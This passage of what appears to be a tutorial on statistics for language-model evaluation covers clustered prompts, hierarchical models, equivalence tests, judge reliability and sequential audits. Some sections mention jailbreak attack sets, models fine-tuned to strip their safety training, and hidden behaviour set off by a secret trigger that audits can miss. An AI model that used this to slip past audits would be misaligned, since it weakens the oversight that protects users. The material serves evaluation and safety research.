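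In the ICML workshop paper *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tried to find the groups automatically by converting each prompt to an embedding and grouping prompts whose embeddings were close. The method tries many numbers of groups, starting from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts, and gives more weight to groupings that explain the observed passes and failures well. Each group has a single success rate with a uniform prior, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the groups' rates.

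Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Each set contained 36 to 64 prompts. Two small models, Pythia and Mamba, answered each prompt 25 times. The researchers then hid a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted their success rates from the rest. Grouping similar prompts reduced the average error by 4 to 73% compared with methods that ignored similarity. They estimate that treating all prompts as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

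The error reductions are good evidence that similar prompts had similar results. They may be larger than an evaluator would get on new kinds of attack, because the researchers used human labels to spread each group of prompts across the hidden and visible parts. For a hidden prompt, there were therefore usually very similar prompts in the visible part.

The method also makes three assumptions that affect the overall score:

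- Prompts with similar embeddings have exactly the same success rate. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so this may fail where safety evaluators most need it.
- Each group counts equally, whatever its size. For Mamba on one set of attacks, this lowered the estimated success rate from 31% to 26%. It is a sensible choice if the benchmark's authors happened to write many versions of one attack, but not if attackers really use that attack more often.
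- The groups in the benchmark are the only ones of interest. The intervals include uncertainty about each group's rate, but not about which groups the authors happened to include.

A correction for dependence should normally widen the interval. The last assumption explains why, with the main embedding model, the corrected intervals were instead narrower than the usual ones in all eight combinations of model and attack set. For Mamba on the same attacks, the usual interval runs from 22% to 40% and the corrected one from 24% to 28%. The narrow interval describes performance on these particular kinds of attack, so it doesn't support a claim about attacks in general.

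### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A clustered standard error corrects the estimated uncertainty of the overall mean. A *hierarchical model* also estimates the rate for each prompt, task or subject. It assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data.

The *beta-binomial* model is a simple example. Each prompt has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the number of passes in m generations is binomial with that rate. The variance of the number of passes is the binomial variance times 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the design effect again. The estimated rate for a prompt is a weighted average of its own pass rate and the overall mean, where the weight on its own rate is

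mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the overall mean is 0.8 and ρ is 0.25. A prompt that passes 4 times out of 10 gets a weight of 0.77, so its estimated rate is 0.49 instead of 0.4. A prompt that passes 0 times out of 2 gets a weight of 0.4, so its estimated rate is 0.48 instead of 0. This adjustment, called *partial pooling*, prevents an evaluator from reading too much into a few generations and has less effect as the number of generations grows.

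Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software for such models in *HiBayES*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. A single attempt at a task there can cost hundreds of dollars, so samples are small. Their statistical models can have several levels, such as attempts within tasks, tasks within subjects and subjects within AI models. Each level has its own distribution, and the software estimates all of them together.

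They applied the method to GAIA, a test in which AI agents use tools to answer questions. Four models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, attempted 165 tasks about ten times each, with some models running at several levels of reasoning effort. This produced 11,650 results. On most tasks the agents either always succeeded or always failed, so the tasks' success rates clustered at 0 and 1. An ordinary binomial model fitted these data poorly, and a beta-binomial model, which can put most tasks' success rates near 0 or 1, fitted substantially better.

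For most GAIA tasks, the second attempt added little to the first, so the effective sample size for a model's average is much closer to the number of tasks, 165, than to the number of attempts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek likewise found that repeated results varied more than a binomial model predicts on AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents.

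Another HiBayES example shows that the choice of statistical model also affects what the overall score means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall rate halfway between the rates for the two subjects.

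Two subjects provide very little information about how much subjects vary in general, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior in which the standard deviation between subjects is typically below 0.1 on the log-odds scale, whereas the two estimates are 1.8 apart on that scale. An evaluator with so few groups should try several priors and report how much the overall interval changes.

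Luettgau and colleagues also suggest that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a model with very few results will have an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, even if the two models perform differently.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as the bootstrap's. However, pooling in a hierarchical model pulls estimates together by design, so a stable estimate can still be wrong.

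### When there are few groups

The cluster bootstrap and the clustered standard error both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. With only a few clusters, the estimate is unreliable and usually too low. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each question generated from a template. He repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and scored a small mathematics model on them. About three quarters of the variance was between templates.

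| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval had almost the same width in every row, so the evaluator could not have seen from it that anything was wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 53% when 40 tasks came from two repositories. It was 0% when they came from one, because redrawing a single cluster always gives the same result. Permutation tests also need enough clusters. With five, there are only 32 ways to swap two models' labels, so the two-sided p-value can never be below 0.06.

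Corrections exist for small numbers of clusters, but they still depend on the clusters in the sample. Qiu instead borrowed ρ from earlier data and multiplied the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. For 10 templates, ρ = 0.74 gives a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77. On the tests with few sources, this raised coverage to 93–98% for GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% for SWE-bench.

Borrowing a value of ρ works only if ρ is similar in the new evaluation. Across 129 systems tested on SWE-bench, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. The correction also failed when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds: coverage was 76% for 10 templates. A safety evaluator may need this kind of score, since people who want a harmful answer can keep trying.

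Labelled groups can belong to larger groups. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, each rewritten at two or three levels of difficulty. When Qiu first divided the templates into pilot and test sets, most of the original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the test set, so he had to divide the templates again by original question. If an evaluator is unsure which grouping is right, the broadest plausible one is usually safest, provided that it leaves enough clusters.

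Groups add variance, and so need a correction, only if a repeat of the evaluation could include different ones. In one of Qiu's checks, each test included only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty in a mathematics benchmark, and the scores varied almost as much as the design effect predicted. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, the usual interval was wide enough.

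The same question arises when comparing models by subject. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the differences between nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. The median ρ was only 0.001, but clusters that large raise the design effect to nearly 2. For one pair the design effect was 31.5, because one model's lead came mostly from particular subjects. An evaluator who cares about only these 14 subjects can ignore that figure, but one who wants to claim that the model is better in general has, in effect, a sample of 14 subjects.

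## Tolerances, sample size and repeated testing

When a test does not reject the hypothesis that a model matches its reference, the evaluator learns little unless the test was likely to detect a mismatch. In the 80/20 example, a test with 100 answers has about a 72% chance of missing a model whose true rate is 0.75. If the evaluator counts every non-rejection as a match, as UnpredictaBench does, collecting less data makes a faulty model more likely to pass.

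A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because no model's pass rate is exactly 80%. A model that passes 79.9% of the time is close enough for almost any purpose, but with 1.3 million independent generations, a test of whether its pass rate is exactly 80% rejects that hypothesis about four times in five.

In an *equivalence test*, the model passes only if the data show that its departure from the reference is smaller than the tolerance ε, which the evaluator fixes in advance. A small sample therefore makes it harder for the model to pass, and a large sample does not make it fail because of a trivial departure.

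### The two one-sided tests procedure

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the model is out of tolerance, H₀: |μ − μ₀| ≥ ε. The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, traces it to drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It has three steps:

1. Test whether the true mean is above the lower bound, using T₁ = (sample mean − (μ₀ − ε))/SE. Reject if T₁ is at least 1.645.
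2. Test whether the true mean is below the upper bound, using T₂ = (sample mean − (μ₀ + ε))/SE. Reject if T₂ is at most −1.645.
3. Conclude that the model is equivalent to the reference only if both tests reject.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within ε of μ₀. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side. Running two tests does not require a stricter threshold, because if the true mean is above the upper bound, the second test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, so the two tests can't both reject more often than that. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) uses this argument for comparing models' answers with people's.

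Suppose the intended pass rate is 80%, the tolerance is 5 points and 486 of 600 independent generations pass. The rate is 81% and its standard error is 0.016, so T₁ is 3.75 and T₂ is −2.50. Both tests reject, and the overall p-value is the larger of their two p-values, 0.006. If 81 of 100 generations pass, the rate is the same but T₂ is only −1.02, so the evaluator cannot conclude that the model is within tolerance.

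A difference test and an equivalence test on the same data can agree or disagree in four ways, as Lakens points out:

| Result | 90% interval | Different from 80%? | Within 5 points of 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of 600 | 78.4% to 83.6% | not shown | yes |
| 81% of 100 | 74.5% to 87.5% | not shown | not shown |
| 82% of 5,000 | 81.1% to 82.9% | yes | yes |
| 74% of 600 | 71.1% to 76.9% | yes | not shown |

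The third row is common in large evaluations. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a tolerance of 10 points to compare each model's accuracy in the two languages. All 12 models had equivalent accuracy in both languages, but on puzzles that were the same in both, McNemar's test also found a significant difference for four models. The largest of those differences was 4.8 points.

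Equivalence tests also work for other features of the behaviour distribution. To compare variances, the evaluator can require the 90% interval for their ratio to lie between, say, 0.8 and 1.25. A distance between whole distributions cannot be negative, so only its upper limit matters. With 100 generations, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound adds 0.136 to the observed KS distance, so the evaluator cannot use it to show that any model is within 0.1 of its reference. If the observed distance is 0.03, the evaluator needs about 380 generations to show this.

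### Non-inferiority

Often a change matters in only one direction. For example, a developer does not mind if an updated model refuses more harmful requests than the old one. In such cases, a *non-inferiority test* uses only the first of the two one-sided tests.

Suppose an approved model and its update are given the same 1,000 harmful prompts, and the developer will accept a fall of at most 2 points in the refusal rate. The approved model refuses 40 prompts that the update does not, and the update refuses 35 that the approved model does not. The refusal rate has therefore fallen by 0.5 points, with a paired standard error of 0.87 points. T₁ is (−0.5 + 2)/0.87, or 1.73, so the update passes with a p-value of 0.04.

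If a developer compares each update only with the previous one, ten updates in a row could pass while the model loses nearly 20 points in total. Comparing every update with the originally approved model prevents this.

For a limit such as "at most 1% failures", a non-inferiority test takes as H₀ that the failure rate f is at least 0.01. By the rule of three, the model needs about 300 generations with no failures to pass.

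### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should be based on the consequences of departing from the intended behaviour. If a service handles a million requests a day, a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate means 10,000 more bad answers daily, and the operator can decide whether that is acceptable.

Researchers often justify a tolerance less directly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats eight models as one group and allows differences of 5 points in "fidelity deviation" among them, because the gap between them and the high-fidelity models is 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about 0.2 standard deviations. Both papers repeat the test with other tolerances. The first tries 3 and 7 points, which is a useful check because 3 is stricter than the original 5. The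 second tries only 5 and 7, which any result equivalent within 3 points automatically passes.

The choice of tolerance can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their internal components. Five pairs were equivalent with a tolerance of 0.02 in the loss, a measure of prediction error, and all ten were equivalent with a tolerance of 0.03. The paper also includes a control with a different kind of router, whose loss differed by 0.033 with a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.041. The control correctly fails at a tolerance of 0.03 but would pass at 0.05, the widest tolerance in the paper. An evaluator can use a control like this to check whether a tolerance is too generous.

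When there is no practical basis for a tolerance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This is a poor rule for approving a model, because a smaller sample would justify a wider tolerance, though it may be reasonable for a psychologist with a fixed number of volunteers.

### How many generations each claim needs

To detect a true difference δ with 80% power, the evaluator needs a sample large enough that the estimate passes the 1.96 threshold in 80% of samples. A normal variable exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80σ/√n gives

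n = (2.80σ/δ)².

An equivalence test can fail to show equivalence because the estimate is too high or too low. If the true departure is zero, 80% power leaves a 10% chance of failure on each side, so the normal quantile for power is 1.28 instead of 0.84. The tolerance ε must then be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, so n = (2.93σ/ε)².

| Claim | Formula | Independent generations |
|---|---|---|
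| The pass rate differs from 0.8, if it is off by 5 points | 2.80² × 0.16/0.05² | about 502 |
| The pass rate is within 5 points of 0.8 | 2.93² × 0.16/0.05² | about 549 |
| The variance is too high, if it is 25% above the reference | 1 + 2 × 2.80²/(ln 1.25)² | about 316 |
| The scores are skewed, if their skewness is 0.5 | 6 × 2.80²/0.5² | about 190 |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | ln 0.05/ln 0.999 | about 3,000, with no failures |

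The difference tests are two-sided at the 5% level, and every reference is an exact value. If the reference is an equally large independent sample with the same variance, each of the first two counts doubles. The other rows have assumptions of their own:

- The equivalence row assumes that the true rate is exactly 0.8. If it is 0.82, only 3 points separate it from the nearer bound, and the evaluator needs about 1,000 generations.
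- The variance row assumes normal scores. An excess kurtosis of 6 makes the count four times as large.
- The skewness row uses the standard error for normal scores, √(6/n), which is only approximate when the scores are skewed.
- The last row has 80% power only if the model fails less than about once in 13,000 generations. At one failure in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 is clean only 22% of the time, even though the model meets the limit.

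Halving δ or ε makes the first two counts four times as large. If the samples are dependent, both counts also increase by a factor equal to the design effect. With ten generations per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.75, the required number of generations rises from 549 to about 4,250, drawn from 425 prompts.

Published claims of equivalence rarely meet such standards. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that compressing a model, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits, had barely changed its quality. None of the sources stated a tolerance in advance or released per-question results from the tests behind its claim.

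Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. With a tolerance of 2 points, about 7% showed equivalence, 23% showed a significant difference, and 71% showed neither. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right.

In a paired comparison, σ² is roughly the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. On MMLU this share was typically 14%, so an equivalence test with a tolerance of 2 points needs about 3,000 questions. On GPQA, a harder science test, it was only 4.8%, so about 1,000 are enough. Singh gives lower numbers, such as 2,164 for MMLU, because his formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. His sample sizes therefore give 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Multiplying them by about 1.39 corrects this.

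### Dividing a budget between prompts and generations

Suppose the evaluator draws G prompts and m generations from each. Let σ_b² be the variance between prompts and σ_w² the variance within them. A prompt's average score has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/m, so averaging over G independent prompts gives

Var(mean) = σ_b²/G + σ_w²/(Gm).

More generations per prompt reduce only the second term. With σ_b² = 0.12 and σ_w² = 0.04:

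| Design | Generations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, once each | 200 | 0.028 |
| 200 prompts, ten times each | 2,000 | 0.025 |
| 2,000 prompts, once each | 2,000 | 0.009 |

Generating ten times as many outputs from the same prompts barely reduces the standard error. But if the evaluator wants to know only about those 200 prompts, the first term disappears, and ten generations per prompt give a standard error of 0.0045.

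New prompts may cost more than new generations, for example if an expert has to write them. If a prompt costs c_p and a generation c_g, the total cost is G(c_p + mc_g). Minimising the variance for a fixed total gives

m = √((c_p/c_g) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)).

Here σ_w²/σ_b² is 1/3, so when a prompt costs 12 times as much as a generation, the best choice is two generations per prompt.

### Budgeting for judges

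When a language model scores the replies, the choice of judge adds error that more prompts cannot reduce. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this error for comparisons between *systems*, each a model with particular instructions. Nine judge models scored the replies of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each, on prompts from three well-known benchmarks. A slightly different group of systems answered a fourth set of prompts, which Anand had chosen because systems scored differently on them.

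If two systems answer the same prompts and face the same judges, a hard prompt or a strict judge affects both equally. The remaining error variance in each system's average score is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i n_j n_r),

where n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of prompts, judges and repeated scorings. The first term arises because systems do well on different prompts, and the second because judges favour different systems. The third covers combinations of system, prompt and judge, and the last covers random variation between repeated scorings. With one judge, the second term stays at σ_sj² however many prompts there are.

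This limits the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variance in average scores due to real differences between systems. If σ_s² is the variance between systems, a single judge's reliability cannot exceed σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_sj²). The table shows this ceiling and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts, each scored three times. Three of the nine judges were a deliberately weak model, an old model and a duplicate of another judge, so Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones.

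| | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, from nine | Judges needed, from six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that would be significant, 1.96√(2σ_δ²). For MT-Bench, with one judge and all 80 prompts, this threshold was 0.54 points. All 17 MT-Bench improvements he found in published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points. A true difference equal to the threshold reaches significance only half the time, so 80% power would require a difference 1.43 times as large.

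This does not refute the 17 papers, because the threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and counts disagreement between judges as error. Counting that disagreement is right for a claim that one system is better in general, but not for a claim about how one named judge scores the system.

Changing the judges' instructions helped more than adding prompts. Replacing a general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 on matched data. Asking judges which of two replies was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this test covered only 11 systems. It also introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. That is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons, so evaluators who use this method need to run both orders.

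With 120 judge calls on MT-Bench, the best design used 30 prompts and 4 judges; with 1,080 calls, it used 108 prompts and 10 judges. Scoring the same reply twice with the same judge was never worthwhile.

### Looking at the results more than once

An evaluator who tests the data after every batch and stops when the result is significant is more likely to get a false alarm than one who tests only once. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated this increase for equally spaced tests of normally distributed data.

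| Looks | False alarm rate, testing at 5% each time | Threshold that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Testing five separate data sets would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing one growing data set five times gives a lower chance because each test includes the earlier data. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites a simulation that found a rate of 14.3% for this case. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is certain.

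Pocock's thresholds work only if the evaluator decides the number of looks in advance. Equivalence tests need the same care, because an evaluator who keeps sampling until the 90% interval falls inside the tolerance will approve too many bad models. Stopping at the first significant result also exaggerates the estimated difference, because the evaluator tends to stop when chance has pushed the estimate away from the reference.

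### Testing many behaviours

If a model matches its reference on 200 behaviours and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, the evaluator can expect 10 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues used, lowers the threshold for each test to 0.05/200, or 0.00025.

Sture Holm's method also keeps the probability of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, and it rejects at least as often as the Bonferroni correction. The evaluator sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, rejecting each null hypothesis until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

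The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the rejections to 5%. The evaluator finds the largest i for which the ith smallest of the k p-values is at most 0.05i/k, then rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018, 0.04, 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. Six are below 0.05. Holm's method rejects two, because the third, 0.008, is above its threshold of 0.05/8. Benjamini-Hochberg rejects five, because the fifth, 0.018, is below its threshold of 0.025, while 0.04 and the larger p-values are above theirs, which start at 0.03. Holm's method is better when a single rejection would block a release, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better when the evaluator wants a list of behaviours to investigate.

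Both corrections make it harder for a difference to reach significance, so treating a non-significant difference as a match becomes even less safe. With equivalence tests, correction makes equivalence harder to show. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), correction reduced the share of comparisons that showed equivalence from 17% to 8%.

If the evaluator will approve the model only when every behaviour passes its equivalence test, the tests need no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that TOST needs none. However, requiring every test to pass reduces power. A model that matches perfectly on 20 independent behaviours, each tested with 80% power, passes all 20 tests only about 1% of the time.

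### A sequential audit, step by step

A company or regulator that monitors a model may not know in advance how many times it will test it. The audit by Richter and colleagues allows a decision after every batch, with no fixed sample size. It measures evidence by the winnings of a hypothetical gambler who bets that the model has changed. If the change is within tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence that the change exceeds the tolerance.

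The audit compares an approved model M with the current model M′. A small neural network φ converts each behaviour score into a number between −1/2 and 1/2.

1. Start with a wealth W of 1.
2. Send a new prompt to both models and score the replies, giving b for M and b′ for M′.
3. Calculate the *betting score*, S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
4. Multiply the wealth by S.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate, stop and report a change.
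6. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far, to make the expected logarithm of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) as large as possible, and return to step 2.

Suppose ε is 0 and the score records whether a reply is toxic. The network has learned to give harmless replies 0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. S is 1.4 if only the current model's reply is toxic, 0.6 if only the approved model's is, and 1 otherwise. Nine prompts with S at 1.4 and none with S at 0.6 raise the wealth to 1.4⁹, or about 20.7, which triggers the alarm. If the approved model is toxic 5% of the time and the current one 20%, the alarm takes roughly 70 prompts to trigger.

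The false alarm guarantee depends on how the test measures distance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two behaviour distributions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average of S is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however often the evaluator checks it. Each bet has to be set before the new scores are known, so the network trains only on earlier data.

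### How well the audit worked

The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten copies of each during fine-tuning. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of the replies. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 samples, the audit detected even the copies closest to the original Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer samples to detect larger changes.

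Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds, gave a false alarm rate below 5% for all three models in 24 runs of up to 4,000 samples. But even a model with no false alarms in 24 runs could have a true rate of 12%, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than these runs.

Richter and colleagues also repeated a KS test after every batch of 25 samples. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the models and in none for the third. They present this as inflation of the false-alarm rate, but a test with a true rate of 5% gives at least 2 false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time. Pocock's figures suggest far more false alarms when a test is repeated 160 times. There may have been so few because the samples shared prompts, and ignoring that pairing makes a test less likely to give false alarms.

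In the experiments with a tolerance above zero, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of mostly unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and turning code into text, which made it more toxic. They set the strictest tolerance, 0.0038, to the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings, including a higher temperature. At this tolerance, the audit detected all five fine-tuned versions in every run. Detection became rarer as they raised the tolerance towards each version's estimated distance from the original, and nearly stopped above that distance.

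The test raised 3 alarms in 24 runs on one version, at two tolerances above that version's estimated distance. With a 5% false alarm rate, 24 runs would produce at least 3 false alarms about 12% of the time, so this could be chance. The estimated distances were also still rising as the network saw more data, so some of these alarms may have been correct.

In the translation experiments, the audit's result depended heavily on how the researchers set the tolerance. They set it to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B this distance was 0.0072, and the audit nearly always distinguished the model from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, within 100 samples. For Llama 3 70B it was 0.0604, and the audit did not flag a difference from Aya 23 35B, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher.

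The absence of an alarm does not show that the model is within tolerance, because being within tolerance is the test's null hypothesis. To approve a model without fixing the stopping time in advance, an evaluator can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true value. The evaluator can stop testing and approve the model as soon as one interval lies entirely inside the tolerance.

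The audit can also miss rare or hidden behaviour, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase, because ordinary prompts seldom produce it. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops similar tests that let the auditor choose new prompts based on earlier results.

### Checking the assumptions

The most direct check is to run the entire procedure on two sets of outputs from the same model. If it raises alarms much more than 5% of the time, an assumption is wrong, perhaps that the samples are independent. Anand did this with separate sets of replies from the same systems and got a false alarm rate of 2.5%. The evaluator should also run the procedure on a model with a known fault, because a test that never raises an alarm would pass the first check.

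Caching can go unnoticed in repeated tests. When Anand first asked judges to score the same replies again, 99.8% of the repeat scores were copies of stored answers, so the judges appeared perfectly consistent. He found the problem by recording each response's identifier.

Monitoring over months also assumes that the judge stays the same. If the company behind the judge updates it, the scores can shift even if the model has not changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system. A simpler precaution is to rescore a fixed set of stored replies at each audit.

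Some assumptions can't be checked from the data, so the evaluator should report how the result changes under reasonable alternatives. In the example where 486 of 600 generations passed, the model was within 5 points of 80%. Several changes could overturn that result:

- **Missing outputs.** Suppose the evaluator actually sent 630 requests and 30 returned nothing. If all 30 would have failed, the pass rate is 77.1% and the 90% interval starts at 74.4%, which is outside the tolerance.
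- **Scoring errors.** Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of good replies and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. If the true pass rate is p, the judge passes a share 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) of the replies. Setting this equal to the observed 0.81 gives p = 0.71/0.85, or 83.5%. The same correction moves the upper end of the 90% interval to 86.6%, again outside the tolerance. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates would widen the interval further.
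- **The scoring rule.** Singh changed only the program that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.
- **The tolerance.** The 90% interval runs from 78.4% to 83.6%, so the result holds for any tolerance above 3.6 points. Reporting that figure lets readers who want a stricter tolerance apply their own.
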